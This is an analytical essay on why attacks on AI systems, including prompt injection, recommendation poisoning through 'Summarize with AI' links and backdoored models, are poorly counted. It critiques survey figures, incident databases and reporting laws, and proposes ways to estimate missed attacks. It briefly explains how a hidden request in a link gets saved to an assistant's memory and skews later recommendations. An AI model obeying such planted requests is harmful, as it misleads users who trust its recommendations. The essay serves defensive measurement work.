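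Many organisations are poorly equipped to investigate AI failures. In *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias*, Jordan Mills (2026) reports a study by the standards company BSI in which three in four businesses had experienced an AI failure in the past year, but fewer than half had a formal process for managing incidents. Without one, a business may fix the fault and never learn what caused it.

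Backdoors are even harder to detect, because a poisoned model may behave normally until the trigger appears. A provider could run all the usual checks on it and find nothing to report.

### Evidence held by different companies

Microsoft's study of "Summarize with AI" buttons shows how evidence can be spread among several parties. To prove that one of these buttons did harm, an investigator would have to show that its link contained a hidden request, someone clicked the link, the assistant saved the request, and a later recommendation changed as a result.

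Microsoft (2026) could see the links in email traffic. It also published searches that let companies find such links in their own email and chat messages and, if they use its link-checking feature, see who clicked them. These searches go back 30 days at most. The company that runs the assistant holds the saved memory, and it may be a Microsoft competitor. Only the user is likely to know whether the recommendation led them to buy something, and they have probably forgotten the button.

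Companies that have evidence of attacks often have little reason to publish it, because doing so can damage their reputation and show other attackers what works. Some organisations compromise by publishing a summary. 0DIN, which collects vulnerabilities that researchers find in AI models, releases a public dataset every week, but most entries contain only the model, the type of flaw, the discoverer and a short description. Leaving out the full details makes an attack harder to copy, but also makes it harder for other companies to check whether the same attack has reached their own systems.

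Outside researchers could fill some of the gaps, but providers' terms of service often restrict attempts to break their models. Testing can also trigger a provider's defences. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* warns that a defender may flag attacks that need many queries, and a thorough test usually needs many too. Providers have good reason to block accounts that behave like an attacker's, but doing so may skew independent tests towards the models whose providers monitor use least closely.

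That leaves companies that sell security products as the main source of figures. They see real attacks in their customers' traffic, so their figures are worth considering, but public reports often exaggerate them. SecureWorld's *How Real Is the Threat of Adversarial AI to Cybersecurity?* repeats the finding that 77% of organisations had an AI-related breach. It adds that the true impact may be larger because many breaches are not reported publicly. That doesn't follow, because the 77% comes from what organisations told a survey and already includes breaches they had kept from the public. Only breaches that they also hid from the survey, or never noticed, could raise the figure.

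### How a number goes wrong

Microsoft found about 50 prompts from 31 companies. The OECD monitor's entry on the study, *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks*, gives the figure as "over 50 companies". The entry's text is marked as AI-generated, and the model that wrote it probably used the number of prompts as the number of companies. Anyone who used the entry to count attackers would overestimate their number by more than 60%.

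The entry's classification is also a problem. The monitor distinguishes incidents, in which AI has caused harm, from hazards, in which it could cause harm. It classifies this case as an incident because Microsoft had tracked actual attempts. But an attempt isn't harm, and Microsoft did not document any changed recommendations. The OECD warns on the page that the monitor's information does not represent its official views, but people who copy the figure into a spreadsheet will probably leave that warning out.

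Automatic classification is becoming normal because there are too many reports for people to read, which is the reason MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) gives for using language models to sort incidents. Unlike a person's occasional misreading, which affects one entry, a model's regular confusion of attempts with harm would affect the whole database and could produce a false but convincing trend.

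In their March 2026 review, Krawczyk and colleagues wrote that an analysis of the "MITRE ATLAS AI Model Vulnerabilities Dataset" had recorded 500 adversarial attacks, of which 53.6% targeted models, 35.2% data and 11.2% deployment. They presented the figure as evidence of the scale of attacks on AI, and suggested that the real number is higher because many attacks go unreported. The figure comes from a 2025 preprint by Olutimehin and colleagues.

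The 500 can't be ATLAS's case studies, because ATLAS had 31 in May 2025 and 57 in a later count. Some of those were tests. In one, MITRE's own testers fooled a commercial face-identification service, and PromptRiskDB, which republishes ATLAS records, labels the case an "exercise". MITRE does not appear to have published any dataset under the name the review gives.

The 500 also can't be a count of ATLAS's techniques, since there are only about 170. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) grades each technique as "Feasible", "Demonstrated" or "Realized", but even the top grade, "Realized", is little evidence of how many attacks there have been. ATLAS gives that grade to finding and downloading public models and datasets, which is only preparation for an attack.

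The percentages correspond to whole numbers of cases (268, 176 and 56), so someone probably counted the rows of a real table. But the table probably doesn't record 500 real events. The dataset's name suggests that the rows describe vulnerabilities rather than attacks, and a total of exactly 500 would suit a sample or a set of artificial examples made for practice. Until someone produces the rows with dates and victims, the figure should not appear in any estimate of how common these attacks are.

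### What do few reports mean?

OWASP's 2026 list ranks prompt injection as the greatest risk for the third year in a row. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that it would not make the top ten if recorded incidents alone decided the order. It ranks first because security practitioners' votes make up about 75% of the ranking and incident data about 25%. If both were scored from 0 to 1, a risk with the highest vote and no recorded incidents would get 0.75, which is higher than a risk that scored 0.7 on both.

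OWASP says that companies work hard to prevent prompt injection, so fewer clear cases reach public databases and the public count understates the risk. Advait Patel, a security engineer quoted by ReversingLabs, says instead that the low count shows the defences are working.

A third possibility is that few attackers bother. Smith and Ingram give this some support by arguing that conventional cyberattacks on AI are often more practical than mathematical ones. But their argument is about attackers who already have access to the computers. An outsider with only an API account or a web page lacks that access, and writing a prompt injection takes no mathematics. Their argument is therefore a much better explanation for why intruders seldom compute adversarial images than for why there are few reports of prompt injection.

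In early 2024, more than 100 malicious models were discovered on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They contained ordinary malware that ran when someone loaded the file. Malware scanners miss backdoors in a model's weights, so the search would have found no backdoors even if they were as common as ordinary malware. The discovery therefore doesn't show that criminals prefer the simpler method.

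The number of records depends on how many attacks people attempt, how many succeed, how many of the successes someone notices, and how many of those someone reports:

records = attempts × success rate × detection rate × reporting rate

Very different situations can produce the same number of records.

| Explanation | Attempts | Succeed | Noticed | Reported | Successful attacks | Records |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
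| Few attackers try | 200 | 50% | 50% | 20% | 100 | 10 |
| Defences work | 100,000 | 0.1% | 50% | 20% | 100 | 10 |
| Victims don't notice | 10,000 | 50% | 1% | 20% | 5,000 | 10 |

The first two situations involve the same amount of harm, although the second needs constant and expensive defence. The third involves 50 times as much. All three look the same in a database that contains only the ten records.

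Searching for attempted attacks can sometimes show whether attacks are rare or just go unnoticed. Researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses for planted instructions and found only 13 designed to steal data. Because they looked for attempts rather than successes, victims' failure to notice can't explain the low number. It seems that few people were trying to steal data through clearly worded injections on public pages. The search did not cover emails or private documents, where an attacker can choose the victim and has more to gain.

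Nobody has done a comparable search for backdoors, and the methods for examining a finished model are unreliable, so the lack of reports is almost no evidence of whether backdoors are common or rare. Attacks on image classifiers are an intermediate case, because providers could search their logs for the runs of near-identical pictures that most of these attacks produce, but they have not published such counts.

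The period that Gartner's forecast covered is the hardest to judge. AIMultiple's catalogue has few entries up to 2022, and most of them describe misbehaving chatbots, not attacks. Far fewer companies used language models then, so attackers had fewer targets, but fewer people were keeping records too.

### What the new reporting laws will capture

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. The definition covers stolen or altered model weights, but only if this kills or injures someone. It also covers a loss of control over a model that kills or injures someone, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

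Few of the attacks on AI services would qualify. A prompt injection that exposes the shop's order histories injures nobody. Copying a model through its API doesn't take the weights themselves. Data poisoning does change the weights, but the developer makes that change unknowingly, and a backdoor that the developer finds in time has hurt no one. The public will learn little about the incidents that do qualify, because the state will publish only anonymous summaries, once a year from 2027.

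New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to large developers with annual revenue over $500 million. Its reporting deadline is 72 hours, shorter than California's, but it closely follows California's approach, so the reports will concern much the same rare events.

The European Union's AI Act is broader, requiring providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of laws that protect fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice for these providers also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model's weights. Providers would still probably not have to report an attack that made an assistant recommend an inferior product to a million people.

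These duties fall mainly on developers, but a customer such as the shop is often the first to see a hostile message. If a prompt injection leaks personal data in Europe, the shop may have to report the leak to its data-protection authority as a data breach, and it may not know that a prompt injection was the cause. None of the laws requires anyone to count failed attempts. The laws should produce better records of disasters, which matter most, but those records cannot show what share of attacks uses a particular technique.

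### What a usable measurement would need

Laboratory results can't replace field data, because an attack that succeeds every time in an experiment may never be used in practice. Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025) criticise existing assessments for concentrating on how well an attack works technically and neglecting where the model is deployed, what other systems it depends on, and whether an attacker could realistically carry out the attack.

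A better measurement would start with a fixed population, such as all the accounts on one provider's API in one month, or a random sample of them. The provider would count attempts, campaigns, successful attacks and affected customers separately, and would separate attacks on its models from criminal uses of them. It would apply the same rules every month so that the results could be compared. It would also need to publish each version of the data, as 0DIN does, so that readers could tell new attacks from old ones added late.

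The provider would then have to estimate how many attacks it misses. One way is to send test attacks through the live system without warning the people who monitor it. If they catch 20 out of 200, the detection rate is about 10%, so if they also caught 30 real attacks, the estimated total is about 300. With only 200 tests, the detection rate could plausibly be between 6% and 14%, so the total could be between about 210 and 500. The estimate could also be off because testers can only send attacks they know about, and real attackers may use others that are harder to catch. No published estimate of attacks on AI services includes a range like this.

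Another way takes advantage of the fact that providers and customers see different evidence. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and checking how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose a provider finds 60 attacks in a month, its customers find 50, and 10 are on both lists. The provider found 10 of the customers' 50, or 20%, so its 60 are probably about 20% of the total:

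60 × 50 / 10 = 300

This works only if attacks on one list are no more likely than the rest to be on the other. But both sides will tend to notice the clumsiest attacks, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

The two sides would also have to recognise when they had found the same attack. Krawczyk and colleagues propose shared records of suspicious models and datasets, with digital fingerprints that still match after small changes. Similar fingerprints for hostile prompts would let a provider and a shop compare lists without showing each other their customers' conversations, but a thoroughly reworded prompt could fail to match.

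A neutral party would have to hold the lists. MITRE already runs a site where companies can report attacks in confidence. According to Anti-Corruption Report, the site accepts reports of model tampering and adversarial data as well as voice cloning, so MITRE would have to separate attacks on models from attacks that use them. The site also depends on volunteers, and companies that volunteer may not be typical. A regulator could avoid this by requiring a random sample of providers and customers to take part. Even then, the estimate would leave out attacks that neither providers nor customers could have seen, such as a backdoor whose trigger has not yet appeared.
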